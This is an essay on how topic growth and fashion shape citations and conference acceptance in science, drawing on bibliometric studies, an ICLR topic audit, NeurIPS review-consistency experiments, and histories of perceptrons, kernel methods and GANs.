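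Some definitions of a growing topic are more obviously circular. *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics* (2017) requires an emerging topic to be new, coherent, fast-growing and highly cited. Anyone who used this definition would find that emerging topics have many citations, because topics with few are excluded. Sjögårde and Didegah took only the growth ratio from this model.

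The h-index was a fashionable topic within citation research itself. Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005 as the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Sjögårde and Didegah mention an earlier study that found what it called a bubble, with papers about the index multiplying rapidly and citations on the topic rising for a short time.

Artificial intelligence is a larger example of a growing topic. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that AI-related papers across the sciences receive more citations a year than other papers, even decades after publication, though their citation rate falls faster after its peak. The growth of AI research could help explain the higher rate, but so could more useful results from AI methods.

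### Crowded topics and unconventional papers

If size cancels out, a paper shouldn't get more citations just because many earlier papers cover the same subject. Imel and Hafen (2025) tested a similar prediction in *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature*, using 53,080 papers from nine disciplines. They converted each abstract into a vector, a list of numbers, so that abstracts with similar content had similar vectors. They then measured how close each paper's vector was to those of the 16 most similar earlier papers.

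Imel and Hafen used five methods of making the vectors, and controlled for a paper's age and number of references. For all five, the effect of crowding on citations per year was small and consistent with zero. Including the measures of crowding made predictions slightly more accurate, so crowding may matter a little in some fields. They counted only papers that already existed, so their result is not evidence against an effect of later growth.

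Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the topic disparity of scientific articles*, found a clearer disadvantage for papers far from the mainstream. They analysed 746,654 papers from 2019 in 49 disciplines and defined a paper's topic disparity as the distance between its vector and the average vector for its discipline. After controlling for the number of authors and the genders of the first and last authors, they found that papers with higher disparity ranked lower in citations in 35 disciplines, including machine learning, and higher in six, including law, linguistics and art history.

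Kim and colleagues suggest that unconventional areas are small and so offer fewer citations. But if every area cited only itself, small areas would do as well as large ones. Their explanation works better if citations between areas are lopsided. A paper at the edge of a discipline usually has to cite some central work to explain where it fits, while a central paper need not cite work at the edge.

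The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. A paper can be far from the average of its discipline and still belong to a crowded specialty. Kim and colleagues also used a language model trained on citations to decide which papers were similar, so their measure of distance may already reflect who tends to cite whom. Imel and Hafen avoided that model for this reason. Neither study measured quality, so Kim and colleagues can't rule out that papers far from the mainstream are weaker on average.

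### Novel and risky work

A paper on a popular topic can still be novel, for example if it applies a method from another field. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for such combinations in 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 by checking whether each article cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs of journals that were less closely related. Only 11% of articles had any new pair. They called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

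Citation counts for highly novel articles varied 15% more than those for comparable articles with no new pairs. After 14 years, highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field and year, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.4%. But during the first three years they were less likely than other articles to be in that group, and moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors.

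Wang, Veugelers and Stephan think novel work may take longer to gain citations because supporters of established ideas resist it or because other researchers need time to build on it. The growth identity suggests another reason for the delay. A paper that starts a new line of research has few papers on the same subject to cite it at first, and its citations rise only if the subject grows. Researchers in other fields may notice it sooner, which would fit the finding that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own. Anyone who judges papers by two or three years of citations will tend to undervalue such work.

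Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, asked whether scientists benefit from taking risks. They built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same abstract mentioned both. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of published links repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. These shares hardly changed, although the number of possible new links rose from 22 times to 188 times the number of known ones.

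Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations in their first three years. Papers with a new link averaged 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist trying to maximize citations would therefore look for a new link if that project were at least 76% as likely to produce a paper as one that repeats known links (8.38 / 11.00 = 0.76). For a new chemical, the threshold is 65%.

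Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower, so the conservative strategy would bring more citations overall. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it because publication databases don't include failed projects. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists, which suggests that some people accept the risk in the hope of exceptional recognition.

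The riskier papers here were already ahead after three years, whereas Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found a slow start. This difference may reflect what was measured. Foster and colleagues compared averages, while the slow start concerned the chance of being in the top 1%. They also used a different measure of novelty. Many of their new links joined chemicals that scientists had already studied alongside the same group of other chemicals. Prize winners and highly cited papers had more of these links than usual, and Foster and colleagues suggest that the links attract attention because a community already works on those chemicals. An equally new idea on a less active topic may take longer to find readers.

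### When a field becomes very large

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 fields. They argue that when too many papers appear, readers can't consider each one on its merits and rely on well-known papers instead. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, so few spread through the whole field.

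In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Across fields, the list of the 50 most cited papers also changed less from year to year when the field was larger. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

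New papers in large fields were less likely ever to reach the most cited 0.1%, but those that succeeded got there fast. Chu and Evans estimate that, for papers from 1980, the climb took a median of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in one with 100,000. The fast rise in the largest fields doesn't fit Price's model, in which papers collect citations gradually.

Fields age as they grow, and they may settle on standard works simply because they are older. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans try to separate the effects of age and size. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. In electrical engineering, the same author's references were about two percentage points more likely to go to the most cited 0.1% of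 papers when the field was ten times larger, so experienced authors changed their habits too. Chu and Evans accept that their analysis can't exclude other causes.

A stable list of famous papers does not prove that a field has stopped advancing. In molecular biology, a 1976 paper on measuring the amount of protein in a sample has been the most cited every year since 1982, and few people would call the field stagnant. Chu and Evans also have evidence from the disruption index, a score from −1 to 1 that is higher when later papers cite a paper without also citing its references. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers had a positive score, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

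Growth in a topic raises the average number of citations its papers receive, but new papers in large fields still struggle to get noticed. This can happen because most of the gain can go to a few papers or to older ones. Suppose a topic grows from 100 papers one year to 200 the next, and each new paper has 20 references. If all the references go to the previous year's papers, those papers average 40 citations. If half go to much older, famous papers, the previous year's papers average only 20, the same as in a topic of constant size where every reference is to the previous year.

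Sjögårde and Didegah's topics were also much smaller than these fields. A fast-growing topic with 20 papers a year can exist inside a field with 100,000, and it may not yet have any classic papers to attract the new citations. An author who joins such a topic early can benefit from its growth, but once it has become a large field of its own, newcomers may mostly cite the papers that made it famous.

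### Do authors cite hot papers to show off?

Authors might also cite recent papers to look up to date, whether or not they found them useful. Nicolaisen and Frandsen (2020), in *Acting hot or not*, tested this with almost 65,000 articles from 42 journals in five fields, including medicine, economics and psychology. Authors with short reference lists have to be more selective, so if many of them cite recent papers to look up to date, those papers should make up a clearly larger share of short lists than of long ones.

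In most cases the share of recent papers depended on the length of the reference list, but the difference was small, and in some cases short lists contained slightly more of the older literature. Nicolaisen and Frandsen conclude that the evidence doesn't support the showing-off explanation. However, they measured how recent the references were, not how popular, so an author who cited a famous five-year-old paper to impress reviewers might not have affected the result.

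### Papers of equal quality

None of these studies compares papers that experts rated as equally good. The identity is the best reason to expect papers on growing topics to get more citations than equally good papers on other topics, because the extra citations it implies don't depend on the papers being better. But papers on growing topics may also be better or worse than others, so the identity doesn't show how much of their advantage in actual citation records comes from growth.

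In machine learning, the most successful researchers seem to have been slower to move to new topics. If they had moved first, that could have made papers on those topics better. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 researchers through the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and took off after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Researchers who were successful before 2012 adapted more slowly. After 2012, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but with less citation impact.

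Bao and colleagues report that this pattern held when they considered topic popularity as an alternative explanation. If so, the researchers who moved gained from something besides a larger audience. Their new methods may have worked better, in which case they were rewarded partly for good judgment and not only for following the fashion.

Conference reviews provide expert ratings of papers, but Xu and colleagues found that scores from different research areas aren't comparable. If reviewers were more generous on a hot topic, a paper on that topic with an average score of 6 would be weaker than a paper with the same score on a quiet topic. If both later received the same number of citations, the hot topic would appear to give no advantage, even though it had helped the weaker paper get as many citations as the stronger one.

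*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* used authors' rankings of their own papers to compare better and worse papers on similar topics. These rankings avoid differences between groups of reviewers. The same data could support a comparison between two papers that an author considered about equally good but whose topics later grew at different rates.

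## Conference records: acceptance by topic in machine learning

Xu and colleagues examined whether conferences favour some topics over others by auditing the scores and decisions for 50,289 submissions to ICLR from 2021 to 2026.

### Acceptance rates across topics

The researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a vector, grouped papers with similar vectors, and picked out the words that distinguished each group. They then searched all titles and abstracts for these words, so a paper could belong to several topics. For the main comparison, they kept the 146 topics that had at least 250 papers, including at least 30 with borderline scores.

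ICLR accepted 30.4% of all the papers, but the rate varied by topic, from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, which are models of three-dimensional scenes learned from photographs. Of 146 topics, 59 differed from the average at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about seven expected by chance. After the strictest correction for making so many comparisons, 19 still differed, including robot manipulation, which had a high acceptance rate, and medical imaging, which had a low one.

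Reviewers also scored topics differently. Papers in the 20 topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 10, and those in the 20 with the lowest averaged 4.49. Topics therefore differ before area chairs make decisions, either because the papers differ in quality or because some reviewers are more generous.

### Papers with the same score

Area chairs might also treat equal scores differently depending on the topic. To test this, Xu and colleagues fitted the model

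log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βS + γY + δₖ,

where P is a paper's chance of acceptance, S is its average score, Y is the year, and δₖ is an adjustment for topic k. They then measured how much worse the model fitted the real decisions without the topic adjustments. If topics made no difference, the test statistic would be about 277, which is the number of adjustments. It was 341.2, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018, allowing for papers that belong to several topics).

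A stricter version of the test counted each paper once and let the relationship between score and acceptance vary from year to year. The statistic was 180.4, compared with an expected 146 (p = 0.028). Both results suggest that decisions depend on something connected with topic that the score doesn't capture. But with almost 49,000 papers, even modest effects should have produced much stronger evidence, so most topics probably make little difference once the score is known.

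That seems hard to reconcile with the audit's most striking figure. Among papers with an average score of about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest, an eightfold difference. Xu and colleagues call this an observed maximum, not a typical effect.

Picking out the topics with the highest and lowest acceptance rates exaggerates the difference between topics. The comparison covered 55 topics, and each of those at the two extremes had roughly 75 papers with that score. If every topic had the same true acceptance rate of 30%, chance alone would produce average rates of about 39% for the top five and 20% for the bottom five.

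The comparison also combined all six years, although typical scores had changed. On ten fast-growing topics, the typical median score fell from 5.46 in 2025 to 4.29 in 2026, so a 5 was below the typical median in 2025 but above it in 2026. A topic with most of its papers in 2026 would have a high acceptance rate at a score of 5 even if area chairs had treated all topics alike in every year.

In 2026 alone, the differences were much smaller. Among papers with a score near 5, the median gap in acceptance rate between two of the 47 topics was 6.2 percentage points. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of topics was 15.3 points. Chance could explain much of these gaps as well. If every topic had 100 papers at that score, each with a 50% chance of acceptance, the median gap would still be nearly 5 points and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles about 13.

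Xu and colleagues also put scores from all six years on a common scale and estimated the score at which a paper on each topic had an even chance of acceptance. The lowest was 4.94, for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out its steps. The highest was 5.75, for activation functions, which are basic components of neural networks. These are again the extremes of a long list, but the fashionable topic had the lower threshold. If reviewers had simply inflated their scores for fashionable work and area chairs had corrected for it, the threshold for that work would be higher.

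### Emerging and declining topics

To study fashion more directly, the researchers compared ten "emerging" topics with ten "declining" ones. An emerging topic had at most five papers in 2023, at least 30 in 2025 and at least 50 in 2026. The declining topics had been established by 2021. Only three of them had shrunk, and the other seven were growing slowly.

In 2026 ICLR accepted an average of 32.5% of papers on the emerging topics, 24.6% on the declining ones and 28.5% overall. For 2025, Xu and colleagues report a gap of 16.0 percentage points between the two groups in their text, but the averages in their table, 40.5% and 27.5%, differ by 13.0 points.

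| Emerging topic | Papers, 2025 | Papers, 2026 | Acceptance rate, 2025 | Acceptance rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning with images and text | 30 | 178 | 40.0% | 34.8% |
| Test-time scaling | 34 | 323 | 55.9% | 37.5% |
| Reducing hallucinations (false statements by models) | 39 | 108 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| Tokenisation (splitting text into units) | 55 | 133 | 43.6% | 31.6% |
| Language models as judges | 72 | 230 | 41.7% | 29.1% |
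| Mathematical reasoning | 85 | 327 | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| Flow matching (a method of generating data) | 85 | 257 | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| Complex reasoning with images and text | 100 | 390 | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Language model agents | 107 | 318 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Masked diffusion language models | 116 | 306 | 41.4% | 37.3% |

The acceptance rate fell for all ten topics, and fell most for test-time scaling, which also grew the fastest. Crowding might explain this. Newcomers may have submitted weaker papers, or reviewers may have found papers less original after reading several similar ones.

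But the table doesn't fit that explanation very well. The five topics with 85 or more papers in 2025 grew roughly three- or fourfold, and their acceptance rates fell by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 3.7 points for the whole conference. The large declines were mostly in topics that had been small in 2025, where rates fell by an average of 12.1 points.

Acceptance rates are unreliable for topics with few papers. ICLR accepted 19 of the 34 papers on test-time scaling in 2025, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 40% to 71%. The published averages also give a topic with 30 papers as much weight as one with 116. If every paper counts equally, the gap in acceptance rates between emerging and declining topics was 10.2 points in 2025 and 8.4 in 2026, so it narrowed much less than in the published averages.

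Selection may have raised the 2025 rates further. Authors knew the 2025 decisions before they submitted papers for 2026, and a run of acceptances, even a lucky one, could have attracted them to a topic. Small topics that had an unlucky year may not have grown enough to make the list. The 2026 rates are safer evidence because those decisions came after the growth that put a topic on the list. They still show an advantage of about eight points.

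The small topics may also have had a real advantage in 2025, if reviewers are more impressed by the first papers on a subject. Ten topics and two years are too few to separate this from luck. A fairer test would select topics by their growth up to some date, then follow all of them, including those that stopped growing.

Topics can lose favour too. In ICLR's official subject area for learning on graphs and geometry, the acceptance rate was 4.9 percentage points above the conference average in 2024 and 5.9 percentage points below it in 2026.

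### Are papers on emerging topics better?

In 2025 reviewers gave papers on the emerging topics higher scores, which may explain their higher acceptance rate. In 2026 the median scores of the two groups were almost the same, 4.29 and 4.22, although the gap in acceptance remained. Area chairs may have favoured the emerging topics, but scores could still explain the gap. Fewer than a third of papers are accepted, so a group's acceptance rate depends on the share of its papers with high scores, and that share can differ between groups with the same median.

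Xu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the differences between topics:

- **Scoring habits.** Some communities may score more harshly or use a wider range of scores. Adjusting for each area's average and spread left 79% of the differences in acceptance between areas.
- **Expertise.** Expert reviewers might set a higher bar. But reviewers on topics with a higher bar did not report more confidence in their judgments (r = −0.10, p = 0.63).
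- **Different priorities.** Area chairs might care more about contribution on new topics and more about soundness on old ones. In fact, topics with a higher bar for one also had a higher bar for the other.
- **Weaker newcomers.** Areas that grew faster did not have larger falls in acceptance (r = −0.05, p = 0.86).
- **Promotional language.** Topics with more boastful titles did not have higher acceptance rates.

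They also added reviewers' disagreement, review length and the number of replies to the regression, and the evidence for a topic effect did not weaken. These checks rule out only simple versions of each explanation. For example, confidence is a poor measure of expertise, and the test for weaker newcomers compared at most 21 broad areas, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

None of the checks can rule out that emerging topics attract better papers. If strong researchers move to a new topic and its reviewers are strict, a paper there with a score of 5 might be better than one with a 5 elsewhere. An area chair who knew this would be right to accept the paper on the new topic, and the lower bar for chain-of-thought papers would then reflect good judgment. Area chairs also read the written reviews, which may contain good reasons that aren't reflected in the scores.

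### Other conferences

The researchers tried to repeat the audit at NeurIPS, where rejected authors decide whether to make their reviews public. For 2024 they found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones. This sample is too lopsided to show whether the same pattern exists there.

*Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives more complete figures for the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Large language models were the most common subject. Their track accepted 49% of its direct submissions, either for the main conference or for a companion publication called Findings. It ranked ninth of 26 tracks, whose rates ranged from 36% for information retrieval to 64% for speech and multimodality. The most popular subject thus had no obvious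 advantage, but ACL gave its senior area chairs acceptance quotas, which make it harder for one track to get far ahead of the others.

ACL also tried to help less common kinds of work. In an earlier survey of the field, 54% of reviewers had complained of papers that were in the right area but on a subject that didn't interest them. Such a reviewer may find nothing wrong with a paper and still give it a middling score. Conferences usually assign reviewers by comparing a submission with the reviewers' past publications. ACL instead matched papers to reviewers by sub-area, language and type of contribution, which it asked both authors and reviewers to specify. Types of contribution included theory, surveys and reproductions of earlier results. About 85% of reviews came from someone matched to the paper by type of contribution.

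Engineering experiments, the most common type, made up 61.5% of submissions and had an acceptance rate of 46.7%. The rate was 50.3% for work on efficiency, 56.9% for theory and 66.3% for reproductions. Surveys, at 44.4%, were the only type with a lower rate than engineering experiments.

Xu and colleagues describe this as the end of a disadvantage for work outside the mainstream. Rogers and colleagues are more cautious, because they can't tell how much was due to the matching and how much to growing interest in such work. ACL used the new system for all direct submissions, so there was no comparison group. The categories are also types of contribution, not topics, so a reproduction study can be about a very fashionable model.

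### Reviewing the same paper twice

Acceptance differs between topics, but individual decisions also involve a great deal of chance. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, when they sent about 10% of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

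In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger scale at NeurIPS 2021. They gave each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random into two committees without telling them about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

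The two committees agreed least about the most prominent papers. One chose 29 for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers for talks and spotlights may be more subjective because it also depends on how many people a paper would interest.

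Chance seems to affect decisions at ICLR about as much as at NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ICLR's records to simulate pairs of committees, and its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per paper, matched the disagreement that NeurIPS had measured.

Chance of this kind can't explain lasting differences in acceptance rates between large topics, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over hundreds of papers. But it does mean that many papers could go either way, and for those a slight preference for a topic would be enough to change the decision.

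The two committees might also share a preference for certain subjects. In both experiments, the organisers looked for reviewers who knew the paper's subject, so a general enthusiasm for that subject would have made the committees agree more. Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that a conference that accepted the papers with the most references would be perfectly consistent but still make the wrong decisions. Stelmakh and colleagues' herding trial at ICML couldn't detect a shared preference either.

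Cortes and Lawrence also divided the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here fᵢ is the judgment of the paper that all reviewers share, bⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. After they removed the effect of generosity, about half of the remaining variation came from fᵢ and half from εᵢⱼ. They call fᵢ the paper's objective quality, but it would also include any liking for the topic that the reviewers shared.

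### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of its 414 accepted papers and found practically no correlation with reviewers' scores (0.05). If reviewers and citing authors both recognised quality, papers with higher scores should have collected more citations. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they also traced, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

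They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Part of the result may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a relationship between scores and citations is harder to see when the scores vary little. They also treat citations as a measure of a paper's quality. A reviewer who judged quality perfectly would still predict citations badly if citations depended mostly on which topics grew over the next seven years.

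The reviewers had also said whether each paper could have a major impact, and their answers correlated at 0.16 with the accepted papers' citations. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to cite. Topic popularity could also explain the correlation, since reviewers are likely to feel surer about topics that they and many others work on.

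In *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found a stronger relationship between review scores and citation rates, with a rank correlation of 0.46 among papers submitted to ICLR 2020. The correlation was only 0.17 within the accepted posters and 0.22 within the rejected papers. Tran and colleagues think much of the overall correlation arose because acceptance itself brings attention. They counted citations in July 2020, only months after the conference, so their figures describe early attention.

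Committees and citing authors also differ about the very best papers. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected the most cited papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, taking the top 30 from each conference for each year from 2021 to 2024 and the top ten for 2025. Only 49 of these 260 papers had been orals, which are papers that a committee selects for a full talk. Committees still did far better than chance, because few accepted papers become orals (55 of 2,334 at NeurIPS 2021).

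Zhao and colleagues then asked what kinds of research each group preferred. They used language models to describe each paper's main idea without naming its subject, and sorted the descriptions into 15 types. Among the papers they could sort, those that questioned an assumption behind earlier work made up 19.5% of orals but only 6.4% of the most cited papers. Those that brought different kinds of data, such as images and text, into a common representation made up 6.2% of orals and 17.4% of the most cited. Orals and rejected papers differed much less, by at most 2.9 percentage points for any type.

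The researchers think that committees reward insight, while the community cites work it can use. They are less confident in this comparison than in the one between orals and rejected papers, because they selected the highly cited papers differently. The sorting may also not have completely removed the effect of topic. Most work that combines images and text belongs to one busy area of research, so its citations could be due as much to the number of people working there as to the papers' usefulness.

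## Fashions and herding in the history of machine learning

Nobody can yet tell which of ICLR's emerging topics will last, but the outcomes of some earlier fashions in machine learning are now clear. Whether people were herding in those cases depends on the evidence they had when they joined or left a topic.

### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to classify images from examples. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It adjusts its weights after a wrong output. The US Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, publicised it in 1958. Rosenblatt later complained about headlines such as "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

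Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote that perhaps a hundred groups were soon experimenting with the perceptron. Their book, *Perceptrons*, set out to establish the model's limits. In the smallest example, a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. It has weights w₁ and w₂, and it answers yes when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. It must answer no when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must answer yes when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

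The perceptrons in the book also have a layer of fixed detectors, each of which takes input from part of an image. The machine then weighs their outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector takes input from the whole image. For the machine to determine whether a figure is all in one piece, at least one detector must take input from more and more points as the image gets larger.

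The proofs are correct but apply only to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with two layers can solve the two-input problem, though in 1969 researchers had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert's case against these larger networks was only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that two of the three main groups had left the field before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group had problems with its own machines and moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. A group at Stanford Research Institute switched to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt continued with small grants. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt was already failing to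 attract larger sums well before the book came out.

These early departures don't look much like a cascade. The people who left had built the machines, so they had better evidence than almost anyone about how well the machines worked.

After Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, newcomers had to rely more on the book's reputation. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a review that single-layer machines had been only a first step. He added that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so failing at this task hardly disqualified a model of human perception. But many readers took the book as a judgment on neural networks in general.

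Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, agreed that the book had shown much less than this. He admitted to some hostility and to a wish to stop neural networks from absorbing research money, but blamed the misreading on a culture in which people wanted one mechanism to explain all intelligence. Neural networks were popular again by then, so Papert had a reason to play down the attack. Minsky had been less apologetic in a 1981 interview, in which he credited the book with stopping a literature of several thousand papers.

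The main rival to neural networks was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In 1976 two of its leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for it. This was weak evidence, because competition was lacking partly because people had stopped working on neural networks. A researcher who avoided neural networks because everyone else did would have provided no further evidence for symbolic AI.

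In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official reading of *Perceptrons* resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, with its own funding and authority. In an earlier thesis, Olazaran goes further and argues that technical superiority can't explain why one side wins a controversy, because what counts as superior is decided in the controversy. This is an assumption of Olazaran's sociological method, not a finding from the interviews. It leaves little room to ask whether neural networks were a bad bet given the computers of 1970. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt, thought that a large machine would have been pointless at the time.

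### The return in the 1980s

Interest in neural networks revived quickly. A meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and its successor the next year had 160. The first large international conference, in 1987, drew 1,500 people, and 2,200 came in 1988. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, three quarters had entered the field since 1984.

They did have new evidence. Back-propagation, which became widely known in 1986, trains networks with several layers by passing information about errors backwards from the output. It overcame the main obstacle Rosenblatt's generation had faced, but the early demonstrations were small. In one, a network learned the two-input problem after 2,232 training cycles, and Papert asked whether people should be impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly.

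The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began funding neural network research again in 1988. Its deputy director of research called this a gamble, because no theory showed that large networks would succeed on large problems. Widrow, who attended a 1986 meeting after two decades away from the field, remembered the enthusiasm fondly. Some of the papers made no sense to him, but nobody was very critical.

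So the crowd of 1987 probably believed more than the evidence supported, even though neural networks eventually succeeded. People can herd towards the right answer, as they can in a cascade.

### The kernel years

In the late 1990s neural networks lost ground again, this time to kernel methods, the best known of which is the support vector machine. These methods use a formula called a kernel to measure how similar a new example is to the training examples, and classify it accordingly. Training a support vector machine means solving a problem that has a single best value, so two people with the same data and settings get essentially the same result. Training a neural network can give a different result each time, depending on its random starting weights.

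The change also affected which papers conferences accepted. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled a remark by the organisers of the 2000 Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) conference that papers with "neural networks" in the title had been less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" or "variational methods" had been more likely.

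As with emerging topics today, this doesn't prove that reviewers were biased, because the ablest authors may have moved to kernel methods.

Supporters of neural networks accepted part of the criticism of them. Simard and colleagues complained of a "confusing plethora" of methods and set out to show that neural networks could get good results without most of the usual tricks. Their simple network matched the best results on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They attributed this mainly to a large training set, which they enlarged with distorted copies of the images, and to a convolutional design, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. The published results showed that neural networks were still competitive on this narrow task.

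Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent the support vector machine, bet a dinner in 1995 that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Larry Jackel, a colleague at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why large networks worked well. Both lost, because the theory was still missing, as Vapnik had expected, but engineers used the networks without it.

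The available data also favoured kernel methods at first. A straightforward kernel method compares every training example with every other, which means about 1.8 billion pairs for 60,000 images of digits and about 720 billion for the 1.2 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet competition. Neural networks don't need these comparisons, so they became more competitive as datasets grew.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network's top five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from another team. Researchers had disagreed about neural networks for years with little evidence to settle the matter, and this result showed a large difference on a public test.

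### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. In one version, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D) over its own images, and in another it minimises the average of −log D. Both quantities fall as D rises, but when the discriminator easily spots a fake and D is 0.01, the second has a slope about 100 times as steep. The second version, which researchers call the non-saturating GAN, therefore gives the generator a stronger training signal when its images are least convincing.

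GANs produced impressive pictures but were hard to train, and there was no good way to measure their failures. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) attributes the flood of new objectives, network designs and training tricks to this combination.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested whether the new objectives were better. They compared seven versions, including the two above, on four popular image datasets, using the same network architecture for all of them. For each version, they tried many random values for settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs with different random starting points. Reproducing the experiments would take a single graphics processor almost seven years.

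Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the matrices that describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. An obvious weakness is that a program could get a perfect score by memorising and returning the training images.

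With enough tuning, nearly all versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN) reached similar scores. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from 2014. They suggest that many reported improvements came from more computation and tuning.

This could happen without dishonesty. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with the same normal distribution. A team tries 100 settings for its own method and ten for the old one, then reports the best score for each. On average, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run, and the best of ten is about 1.5 better. The new method therefore appears better by about one standard deviation. If every team does this, published results will appear to show steady progress even though the methods remain equally good.

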